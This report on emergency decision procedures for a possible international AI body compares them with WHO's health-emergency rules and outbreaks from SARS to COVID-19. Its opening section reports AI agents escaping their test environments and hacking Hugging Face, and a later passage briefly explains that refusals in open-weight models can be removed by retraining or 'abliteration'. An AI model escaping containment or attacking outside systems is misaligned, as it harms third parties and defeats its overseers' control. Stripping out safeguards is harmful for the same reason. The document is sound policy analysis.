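# Emergency decision procedures for an international AI body, and what health crises teach about them

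## What an AI emergency would ask of an international body

An emergency decision procedure is a set of rules, agreed before a crisis, that lets an international organisation act without first asking all its member states. For instance, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern, the formal global alert about the spread of a disease, without a vote of member states. Nobody holds a comparable power over artificial intelligence. In the autumn of 2026 several groups of governments asked for closer cooperation on dangerous AI, and one group raised the possibility of a new institution, but none has settled how such a body would make urgent decisions.

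Suppose a developer publishes an AI model, and a day later a university laboratory finds that the model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, or can break into hospital networks with little help. By then people in dozens of countries have copies. The developer is in one country, the computers hosting the copies are in several others, and the victims could be anywhere. Some governments will want the copies taken down at once, others will want to see the evidence, and at least one may regard the finding as an attack on its industry. These governments have not agreed where to take the question or who would judge whether the laboratory is right.

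The case is hypothetical, but AI systems have already caused trouble outside the companies that developed them. In July 2026, AI agents built by the American company OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### Weights, copies and the off switch

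A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next, and training adjusts them until the output is good. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without help from the company that trained it.

The files that hold a model's weights can be transferred quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which an office connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about two and a quarter hours. Running a model of this size takes a server with several specialised chips, so most home computers cannot run it, but universities, companies and criminal groups can rent such servers by the hour.

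Many frontier models, meaning those at or near the most capable level of their time, run only on their developer's computers. Users send requests to the developer's data centre and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, block an account, or withdraw the model from everyone. Governments can also order a developer to withdraw a model. According to the trade publication Capacity, the Trump administration forced Anthropic, another American developer, to take its latest models offline under export controls, which the company did not think warranted.

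In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, copy and alter them. Researchers and small companies gain a great deal from this because they can study and adapt the model without asking permission. But the developer can no longer shut the model off. It can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to delete theirs, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. The model's built-in refusals also do not last for long, because users can remove them through retraining or through abliteration, which means finding and removing the pattern inside the network that produces refusals. A served model is in much the same position once its weights are leaked or stolen.

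In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (November 2026), developers promise mechanisms to shut down models "within their control". But on open-weight models, they only acknowledge the risk that people will strip out the safeguards and the importance of addressing that risk.

Delay therefore does different harm in the two cases. If a body takes ten days to ask for the withdrawal of a served model, the harm continues for those ten days, but the withdrawal still works. With open weights, each hour of delay allows more copies, which no later decision can recall. Much of the useful control over open-weight models must therefore come before release, but some measures still help afterwards. Hosting sites can stop distributing the file, which keeps it from less determined users. Firms that rent out servers can refuse to run it, hospitals can repair the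 software flaws it exploits, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for the sequences it suggests. These steps depend on many actors in many countries, who must first receive the same warning and believe it.

Even when a model can be shut off, a country that buys access to it from abroad depends on the developer, and on the developer's government, to do so. Capacity reported that French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models can be dangerous, but called the action against Anthropic's models a "strictly nationalist" reaction. At a summit in November 2026, allAfrica (2026) reported, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, and said that this had to be a condition of the sale. Such a clause would protect Barbados from the service it bought,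 but would not stop an attacker abroad from using the same model against Barbadian banks.

### How states decide together

States usually reserve the main decisions of an international organisation for an assembly in which each has one vote. Governments need notice of a meeting to study the papers and instruct their delegates. The rules of the UN General Assembly require sixty days' notice of a regular session and ten to fourteen days' notice of a special one. An emergency special session can open within twenty-four hours of a request from the Security Council or a majority of the members, but its resolutions on the emergency are recommendations.

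Many bodies also prefer consensus, which means that the chair adopts a text if no state objects. States that have not objected find it harder to disown the result, which is an advantage where nobody can enforce it. But consensus can be slow. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of clearing a decision within a day, the chance that all of them would clear it would be 0.99^193, or about 14 per cent. Real governments watch one another, which can speed up agreement or stall it. Still, the calculation shows why requiring unanimity is poorly suited to a deadline of hours, even when almost no state is opposed.

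Unlike most international bodies, the UN Security Council can meet the same day and issue binding orders. Its fifteen members keep representatives at headquarters all year. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto. Most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese companies, so the two governments best placed to act on an order could also veto it.

### Delegation and its limits

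States usually get around this by delegating, which means giving an official or a committee the power to act for them without asking them each time. Political scientists study delegation with principal-agent theory, which economists first developed for relationships such as that between shareholders and the managers they hire. Here the states are the principals, and the official, committee or secretariat that acts for them is the agent. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, which the principal must be able to revoke.

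An agent stays on duty between meetings of the assembly. It builds up expertise that most member states could not afford alone, and it can report an unwelcome finding about a powerful country that no single neighbour would want to announce. But its interests differ from those of the states. Officials may raise the alarm too often because they fear blame for a missed disaster, or too late because they depend on a large donor. The states cannot easily tell which has happened, because the agent usually knows more about the event than they do.

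States respond by writing limits into the grant of power. They can confine the agent to certain subjects, or name a trigger, the condition that must hold before the emergency powers start. They can require it to hear outside experts first and to publish its reasons afterwards. Often they let it advise but not command. Each limit gives some protection against misuse, but several cause delay. An agent that must consult a committee, for example, has to reach the committee's members first, even on a Sunday. The central choice in any emergency procedure is how much delay to accept for how much control.

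The rule for ending an emergency power matters as much as the rule for starting it. In a body that decides by consensus, one state can keep an emergency measure in force against the wishes of all the others if the measure runs until members cancel it. An expiry clause, under which the measure lapses on a set date unless members renew it, lets one state end it instead. Such a clause makes it easier for wary governments to agree to delegate authority, because they can be sure of getting it back. It also gives a government that wants to protect its own developer a reason to wait for the measure to lapse.

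### What exists for AI in late 2026

The United Nations has two standing arrangements for AI, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who assess the evidence but do not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of states, companies and others, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The EU's statement to the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on the subject. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in remarks carried by allAfrica that it was the first discussion of AI of any kind for 111 of the countries taking part.

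Neither arrangement is designed to act quickly. The panel published its account of the Hugging Face incident in September, about two months after the event, which is quick for a scientific body but far too slow for an emergency warning.

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, tried to go further that same month with an appeal launched on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies for mandatory testing before release, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

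That last phrase is the closest the appeal comes to an emergency procedure, and it would only have the institution call a meeting. The appeal does not specify what the meeting could decide or by what majority. The trigger is also a model's measured ability rather than an incident, so a weaker model that someone had used to cause serious harm might not lead to a meeting.

Leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission backed the appeal at its launch, among them those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The number of countries rose to twenty-one a day later. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Some of these countries were open to the aim, though. Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, hoped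 to broker his own global agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Britain, France and Japan then signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with six other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

The Declaration's signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They see value in classifying incidents the same way, but do not promise to do so. The Declaration goes no further on a joint body than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

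Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language news agency report. Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, which would cover testing, safeguards, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that cannot yet put such rules into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework within a year, along with more openness about serious incidents and near misses. An alarm system could draw on these measures, but the proposal does not specify who would raise the alarm. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the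 work will fall to a successor.

The United States is the main obstacle to an international AI body with its own authority. When the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. China, by contrast, favours an international institution, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. But that does not mean China has agreed to let such an organisation inspect or restrict Chinese models.

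The United States does accept some forms of contact. After a summit in Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. By 17 November, however, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even if the channel works, every other country would have to wait for one of the two governments to pass on an alert. The United States may find it easier to accept an international body that warns and advises than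 one that gives orders, but nobody has yet presented it with a detailed proposal for either.

### Six questions for every case

Health authorities have faced the same difficulty for longer. Since 2003, WHO, the European Union's health institutions and their partners have repeatedly had to act across borders before the facts were clear, and one can check the dates, votes and consequences of their decisions. One can compare those cases with one another and with AI by asking the same six questions of each.

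- Who may raise the alarm? If only the government of the developer's home country can do so, commercial interest or embarrassment may keep it quiet.
- Who decides that the emergency is real: an official, a committee of experts, or the states themselves?
- How fast must they decide, counting from the first report and not from the first meeting?
- With what force? Advice can go out sooner than an order, but it depends on others choosing to follow it.
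- What must governments and companies disclose, and to whom? For AI this is awkward, because a full account of how a model helps someone to make a pathogen is itself partly a recipe.
- When does the power end? An outbreak usually subsides, but published weights stay in circulation, so a power that lasted "until the danger has passed" might never lapse.

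## SARS in 2003 and the World Health Organization's emergency rules

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a form of pneumonia caused by a coronavirus. It infected about 8,100 people in some thirty countries in 2002 and 2003 and killed at least 774 of them. There was no vaccine, so health authorities stopped it by finding patients and isolating them. The World Health Organization (WHO) helped by issuing warnings that its rules did not provide for. In 2005, its member states wrote much of what WHO had done into new rules.

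### An outbreak outside the rules

The earliest known patient fell ill in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong on 16 November 2002. WHO heard nothing official from China until February 2003, when the government reported 305 cases of an unexplained pneumonia. On 21 February, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night at a hotel in Hong Kong, and WHO linked all the earliest and most severe outbreaks to contact with him.

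In early March, seven health workers in Hanoi, Vietnam, fell ill after treating one patient, and Carlo Urbani, a WHO epidemiologist, linked their illness to the one in Guangdong. By 10 March there were 22 cases, and Urbani told WHO that something new and important was happening, according to spiked's *WHO's to blame for the SARS panic?* (2003). WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, two days after Urbani's warning and 116 days after the first known case. It knew of 55 cases by then, and it advised hospitals to isolate patients and protect their staff. It issued emergency travel advice on 15 March.

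China's reports were still incomplete. In April a military surgeon told journalists that army hospitals in Beijing were treating far more patients than the government admitted. The government then raised its count for the city from 37 to more than 300 and dismissed the health minister.

The International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on the international spread of disease, were of little use during the SARS outbreak. The version then in force dated from 1969 and originally covered six diseases, but amendments in 1973 and 1981 reduced the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). SARS was not on the list, so the regulations did not oblige China to report it. They also gave WHO no express power to warn travellers about it. WHO could point to its constitution, which makes it the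 coordinating authority on international health work, but that is a weak basis for telling people to stay away from a particular city.

Governments had known for years that the list was out of date. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members have a vote, called for a thorough revision of the regulations in 1995. WHO began work the next year, after outbreaks of cholera in Latin America, plague in India and Ebola in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) Chronology*. The revision was unfinished when SARS broke out. The Assembly adopted the new regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007.

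### Toronto objects

On 2 April 2003 WHO advised travellers to consider postponing all but essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. On 23 April it extended the advice to Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. It based these decisions on the number of current patients, the number of new cases each day and the risk that visitors would carry the virus home.

The advice was not binding, but Canada protested loudly because it feared economic damage. On 29 April, after talks with Canadian officials, WHO Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland announced that the advice for Toronto would end. She said the outbreak had "lower magnitude than seven days ago", as PBS NewsHour's *SARS-Related Travel Advisory for Toronto Lifted* (2003) reported.

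Ontario declared an emergency on 26 March. After a tense Easter week, Toronto's health officials also became convinced too early that the worst was over, according to *Emergency Response System Under Duress*, a teaching case on the outbreak. WHO took Toronto off its list of areas with recent local transmission on 14 May but put it back on 26 May, after the virus had caused a second outbreak. SARS killed 44 people in the Toronto area.

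The second outbreak shows that the officials were too confident, but it does not settle whether WHO was right to warn travellers. The advice was meant to stop visitors from carrying the virus elsewhere, and nobody can say how many infections it prevented in a week. It is equally unclear whether WHO withdrew it because case numbers had fallen or because Canada had complained. The regulations of the time gave Canada no right to a hearing before WHO named Toronto and set no date for reviewing the advice, but the later rules deal with both points.

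### What governments must report

The current regulations are the 2005 text as amended several times since, most importantly in 2024. The amended articles appear in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024).

Each state must have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO keeps its own contact points on call for these offices, and states must confirm the offices' contact details every year. Without these arrangements, an urgent message could sit in a ministry's general inbox over a weekend.

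National authorities must be able to assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO may therefore hear of an outbreak up to 72 hours after the national authorities do. But a hospital director or provincial governor who hides an outbreak can delay notification for weeks, because the 72 hours begin only when the report reaches the national level.

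Annex 2 of the regulations sets out which events governments must report. They must report even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or human influenza caused by a new subtype. WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025) specifies that the influenza rule applies even if the infected person is not ill. For other events of possible international concern, including those with an unknown cause, officials must answer four questions.

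- Is the impact on public health serious? It is if the number of cases or deaths is large for that place and time, if the event could have a high impact, or if the country needs outside help.
- Is the event unusual or unexpected? Examples are an unknown agent, symptoms worse than doctors would expect, and the return of a disease that the country had eliminated.
- Is there a significant risk of international spread? Officials look for links to similar events abroad, and for patients who have recently travelled or met travellers.
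- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? Signs of this include restrictions after similar events in the past, exported food as a suspected source, and questions from foreign officials or journalists.

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. The annex sets no number of cases or deaths for any of the questions, so officials can use it for a disease that nobody has seen before, which was impossible with the old list. But without set numbers, a reluctant government has room to answer no. The fourth question partly makes up for this, because it concerns how other countries are likely to react rather than the danger itself. A government that keeps quiet because it fears for its exports therefore has a reason to answer yes to it. A trigger for AI incidents could use the same form, with different questions.

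### A cluster of pneumonia

Suppose a hospital in a port city admits nine people with severe pneumonia within a week. Two are nurses who work there. Tests for influenza and other common causes come back negative. The hospital tells the regional health office, and the report reaches the health ministry at nine on Monday morning.

None of the four always-notified diseases has been confirmed, so the ministry turns to the questions. Since the 2024 amendments, Annex 2 has expressly included clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause among the events that officials must assess with these questions. Nine such cases in a week is far above normal for the city, and under the annex, infections among health staff are a sign of high impact, so the answer to the first question is yes. The answer to the second is also yes, because the agent is unknown. With these two answers, the ministry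 already has to notify WHO.

The other two answers add to the case. One of the patients attended an international trade fair a few days before falling ill, which suggests a risk of spread abroad. SARS led to travel restrictions, so a similar outbreak might too.

The ministry has until nine o'clock on Wednesday to finish its assessment and until the same time on Thursday, at the latest, to notify WHO. It sends the information it has, including the number of cases, the laboratory results and the measures taken so far, and must keep WHO informed as it learns more. It does not need to know the cause. If the illness turns out to be Legionnaires' disease from a hotel's air conditioning, the ministry will have done some extra paperwork and perhaps suffered some embarrassment. A notification does not declare an emergency. WHO then assesses the risk, and most such events never become a PHEIC.

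### When a government stays silent

Such a system would fail if WHO could use only governments' reports. Under Article 9, WHO may also consider reports from other sources, such as doctors, laboratories or the press. Before acting on such a report, WHO must consult the government concerned and try to verify it. The government then has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever public health information it has. If a traveller brings a disease across a border, the country that finds the case should also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

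WHO cannot enter a country without the government's consent. It must offer to help assess the event, and the government may refuse. If the risk is great enough, WHO should then share what it knows with other states while continuing to press the government to accept. These rules would have put WHO in a strong position in early 2003, when it depended on what China chose to tell it.

The rules also reward governments that come forward. WHO generally does not share a government's own notification with other states until one of several conditions holds, such as a declared PHEIC, confirmed international spread, or evidence that control measures are unlikely to work. Information from unofficial sources does not have the same protection, so a government that expects the news to leak does better to report it first. However, neighbouring countries may have to wait for a warning while WHO checks the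 facts.

### Who declares the emergency

Only the WHO Director-General can declare a PHEIC. Article 1 defines it as an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and that may require a coordinated international response. A risk of spread is enough, so the definition does not require any deaths, or even any cases abroad. The regulations define disease regardless of its origin, so the release of a pathogen from a laboratory could qualify.

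Under Article 12, a Director-General who thinks that an event meets the definition must consult the state where it is happening. If they agree that it does, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, what WHO should recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General also asks the Committee whether there is an emergency. The state may present its case to the experts, but it may not ask them to postpone the meeting for this purpose. The Director-General then makes the final decision, so the state has no veto, but it does get the hearing that Canada lacked in 2003.

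Article 12 is less clear about the order of events when the state agrees. It then requires the Director-General to seek the Committee's advice only on recommendations, but it also lists that advice among the matters to consider before any declaration, along with information from the state, the Annex 2 test, the scientific evidence and a risk assessment. The Ebola outbreak of May 2026 made it a practical question whether a Director-General may declare an emergency first and consult the experts afterwards.

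Article 48 lets the Director-General choose the Committee's members, mainly from a standing roster of experts. At least one member should be nominated by an affected state. Each state may have one expert of its choice added to the roster, but governments had designated only six of the 67 people on it in September 2025. WHO asked the other states to name their experts, since it is easier to find a nominee before an outbreak than during one.

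Article 49 allows the Committee to meet by telephone, by video or in writing. Dolea's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* describes how WHO's secretariat runs these meetings. Staff consider whether to call the Committee each time they make a rapid assessment of an outbreak. They check members for conflicts of interest before every meeting and hold the meetings by video. Members need not agree, and the Committee's report records differing views without naming who held them.

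The Committee is a loose check on the Director-General, who selects its members, sets its agenda and may disregard its advice. But the Director-General cannot overrule it secretly, because he or she must send all states the Committee's views and the names of its members, and later make both public.

### Advice that expires

Once a PHEIC exists, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations under Article 15. These may include screening travellers on departure, tracing the contacts of patients, or quarantining people who may be infected. The recommendations must not restrict travel and trade more than other reasonably available measures that would protect health equally well.

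Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time. Under the rules, they cannot continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, but the Assembly agreed to let the recommendations on polio and COVID-19 run longer. The emergency itself has no fixed end date and lasts until the Director-General, after hearing the Committee, finds that the event no longer meets the definition. The polio emergency declared in May 2014 was still in force almost ten years later.

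Nannini and Burci (2024) pointed out in *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* that the recommendations are not binding and that the regulations contain no mechanism for checking whether states follow them. WHO's annual report to the Assembly does not name the states that ignored the advice, although Dolea noted that WHO's regional offices track its use.

During the recent negotiations, some states proposed deleting the word "non-binding" from the definition of recommendations. An expert committee advised against this (WHO, 2023). It noted that the change would require governments to rethink how WHO adopts recommendations, and that in an emergency recommendations "may work better if they are not mandatory". The Toronto affair helps explain why. Canada fought hard against advice that was not binding, and governments would hardly let one official issue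 orders within a few days on the same evidence.

Under Article 43, states may go further than WHO recommends, but they must base their measures on scientific principles and the available evidence, and choose the least restrictive measure that would work. If a measure significantly interferes with international traffic, the state must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons. Refusing entry to travellers or goods, or delaying them for more than 24 hours, generally counts as significant interference. WHO may ask the state to reconsider, and the state must review the measure within three months. Any country harmed by the measure may ask for talks.

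A government must therefore explain itself to WHO if it closes its border, but not if it ignores the recommendations altogether. The drafters had good reason to worry about overreaction, because if reporting an outbreak brings an immediate travel ban, the next government will be tempted to conceal one. But under Article 43, WHO can only ask a government to lift a ban. It cannot lift the ban itself or punish the government for keeping it.

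### The 2024 amendments

COVID-19 exposed many weaknesses in these rules, and in January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of changes. Other governments added their own, bringing the total to more than 300 proposals. After negotiations that nearly collapsed, the Assembly adopted a much smaller package by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session.

The best-known change is a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. The Director-General first decides whether an event is a PHEIC and then whether it meets four further conditions. A communicable disease must have spread widely to and within several states, exceed the capacity of their health systems, and cause substantial social or economic disruption. For each of these three conditions, a high risk is enough, so the Director-General need not wait for hospitals to fill up. The fourth condition is that the event requires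 rapid, fair and more closely coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

The new level adds little legal force, because the articles on WHO's response and its temporary recommendations apply to every PHEIC, whether or not it is a pandemic emergency. The higher level is chiefly a stronger warning. The rules still lack an early alert for events that fall short of a PHEIC, because states rejected a proposal for one. Dolea argued that the announcement of an Emergency Committee meeting already serves as an alert. Governments do tend to notice such an announcement, but it comes with no recommendations.

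Other amendments require WHO to work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other health products during an emergency, which many developing countries had demanded after COVID-19. A new mechanism is to coordinate funding for poorer states. Each government must name an authority to coordinate the regulations at home, in addition to its focal point. A committee of all the parties will discuss how well the rules are working, but it may only advise and assist. The Director-General must send states the evidence behind any temporary recommendations.

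The amendments did not shorten the main deadlines. States still have 24 hours to notify WHO after an assessment, and the Director-General and the affected state still have 48 hours to agree. Negotiators evidently found it easier to add a level of alarm than to give governments less time.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). Under WHO's constitution, changes to the regulations bind every party that does not reject them by a deadline, so one slow government cannot hold up the rest. The deadline for most states was 19 July 2025, ten months after the Director-General formally notified them.

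The United States sent its rejection the day before (Aboulenein, 2025, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*). Argentina, Israel and Italy also appear to have rejected the amendments for political reasons, mainly concerns about sovereignty. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines rejected them because they needed parliamentary approval and had run out of time. Several of these seven told WHO that they supported the changes and would withdraw their rejection once their parliaments had agreed. An earlier amendment, meant to bring new rules into force sooner, had cut the time for rejections from eighteen months to ten. The shorter deadline also pushed governments that supported the changes into formally rejecting them.

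WHO's *International Health Regulations*, an overview of the rules, lists the amended text as applying to 182 of 196 parties. The count leaves out the eleven states that rejected the amendments, as well as Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had refused the shorter timetable. The amendments could not take effect for those three before 19 September 2026. Some other countries, including France, Ireland and South Africa, accepted the amendments but gave themselves until the same date to adapt their laws.

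States that rejected the amendments remain bound by the earlier version. They still have to notify WHO of outbreaks, and a PHEIC means the same for them as for other states. But if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, the United States will not be obliged to recognise that level of alarm.

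## Disputed alarms from swine flu to mpox, 2009 to 2024

WHO's Directors-General had declared eight international emergencies (PHEICs) under the 2005 regulations by the end of 2024. Those for polio and the Zika virus caused relatively little argument about timing. Critics accused WHO of acting too readily or, more often, too late in the other six. The table shows the number of days from the first official report to the first meeting of the Emergency Committee and to the declaration.

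| Event | First report | First meeting | Declaration | Days to meeting | Days to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | 7 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 136 | 138 |
| Ebola, Kivu | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 77 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 22 | 30 |
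| Mpox, first alarm | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 47 | 77 |
| Mpox, second alarm | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 265 | 265 |

The counts depend on the starting date. Mexico told WHO about an unusual cluster of respiratory illness on 12 April 2009, six days before the United States reported the new influenza virus. Ebola had been spreading in Guinea since December 2013. Mpox has been present in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for decades, so the count in the last row starts from WHO's first public notice that the more dangerous type of the virus was spreading there through sex.

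### Swine flu: a fast alarm and a secret committee

Swine flu was a new strain of H1N1 influenza. American laboratories found it in two children in California, and within days Canadian scientists found the same virus in patients in Mexico, where some people had died. The procedure for declaring a PHEIC had never been used. Director-General Margaret Chan declared one on 25 April 2009, on the advice of a committee that met for the first time that day, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*.

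WHO had a separate scale for influenza, with six phases that depended on how far a virus had spread. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) lists the steps. WHO moved from phase 3 to phase 4 on 27 April. Two days later the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur held a small meeting, the full committee agreed electronically, and WHO moved to phase 5. On 11 June it announced phase 6, a pandemic.

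That last step committed public money because several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" for vaccine that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. The British politician Paul Flynn described these contracts in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators. Most patients had only a mild illness, and Flynn accused WHO and European governments of wasting large sums and frightening people without cause. He also suspected that drug companies had influenced the main decisions.

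WHO made this suspicion worse in two ways. One of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on spread. Staff changed the wording during the outbreak without notice or explanation, so it looked as if WHO had loosened its definition to fit the virus. WHO also kept the committee members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure, and published the names only in August 2010, when the emergency was over. Healio (2010) reported that one member had consulted for the drug companies Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, and that WHO considered none of the declared interests serious enough to exclude anyone.

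WHO usually withheld the names of its expert advisers until the end of a consultation, which often took one day, but the swine flu committee served for more than fifteen months. An outside committee's 2011 review of the affair, WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies*, found no evidence of malfeasance but concluded that the secrecy had fed the suspicions it was meant to prevent. WHO now publishes the names at the start of a consultation.

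The charge of overreaction is harder to settle. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,000 deaths by April 2010, but most victims were never tested. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the virus killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year, most of them under 65. Chan's declaration of a PHEIC is easy to defend, because nobody knew then how deadly the virus was. The contracts are harder to defend, because governments had tied a large purchase to a trigger based on how far the virus had spread, regardless of how ill it made people.

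### Ebola in West Africa: five months of waiting

WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. By the end of the month, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the outbreak's scale unprecedented, while WHO played it down. In *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016), the American lawyer J. Benton Heath describes WHO's approach that spring as deference. Headquarters in Geneva let the regional office for Africa, whose director is chosen by the region's governments, take the lead, and stressed that each state was responsible for outbreaks on its own territory.

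Staff also worried about how the affected governments would react. *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* (Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, 2022) quotes leaked emails in which senior officials called a declaration a last resort that "could be seen as a hostile act". One official feared that the recommendations accompanying a PHEIC might hurt a country without helping public health.

On 20 July a sick passenger from Liberia carried Ebola to Lagos, Nigeria, by air. WHO treated this as the point when a regional problem became international. Heath calls that reasoning "paper thin", because Ebola had already crossed land borders between three countries and the regulations require only a risk of international spread. The committee met on 6 and 7 August and agreed unanimously that there was an emergency. Chan declared it on 8 August, 19 days after the flight. By then there were more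 than 1,700 reported cases and over 900 deaths.

The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. Nobody can say how many of them an alarm in April would have saved, because a declaration gave WHO no extra money, and West Africa above all needed treatment beds, trained staff and safe burials. Still, a WHO-appointed panel blamed the delay partly on a lack of "independent and courageous decision-making" by the Director-General and the secretariat. The UN sent its own emergency mission in September, which many people saw as a vote of no confidence in WHO.

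### Ebola in Kivu: three refusals

The Democratic Republic of the Congo announced another Ebola outbreak, in North Kivu province, on 1 August 2018. Armed groups controlled parts of the area, and attackers repeatedly hit treatment centres. The Emergency Committee met on 17 October 2018, 12 April 2019 and 14 June 2019, and each time advised against declaring a PHEIC.

In April the members saw no added benefit in a declaration. By the June meeting, the virus had reached Uganda. The committee then accepted that the outbreak was an emergency for Congo and its neighbours, but not an international one, and complained that donors had not paid for the response. Members also feared that a declaration would lead other countries to close borders and cut trade. On 14 July health workers confirmed a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border. Three days later the committee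 changed its advice, and Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. By then there had been more than 2,500 cases.

Critics objected that the committee had added its own test, since the definition of a PHEIC does not require an alarm to do any good. Their legal argument was the stronger one. But the delay probably did less harm than the one in 2014, because hundreds of WHO staff were already in the area and health workers were giving people an effective vaccine. The virus did not spread abroad apart from a few cases in Uganda, so the committee's judgement of the global risk also proved sound.

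### COVID-19: a split committee and a lost month

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a disease-monitoring website, a notice from the city's health commission and an enquiry from Taiwan. It asked China for information the next day and alerted all governments on 5 January. Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The Emergency Committee met for four and a half hours two days later but could not agree.

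China then announced that it would shut down transport out of Wuhan, and Tedros recalled the committee for 23 January. The members had reports of 557 confirmed cases in China and 17 deaths, and a preliminary estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others (WHO, 2020). Several members still thought it too early to declare a PHEIC, "given its restrictive and binary nature". The committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert and offered to meet again in about ten days.

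The committee met again after seven days, when Tedros had returned from a trip to China. Confirmed cases there had risen almost fourteenfold, to 7,711, and the virus had spread between people in three other countries. The members now agreed there was an emergency, and Tedros declared it the same day, 30 January. The committee advised against restrictions on travel and trade. According to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), it also wanted people to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China".

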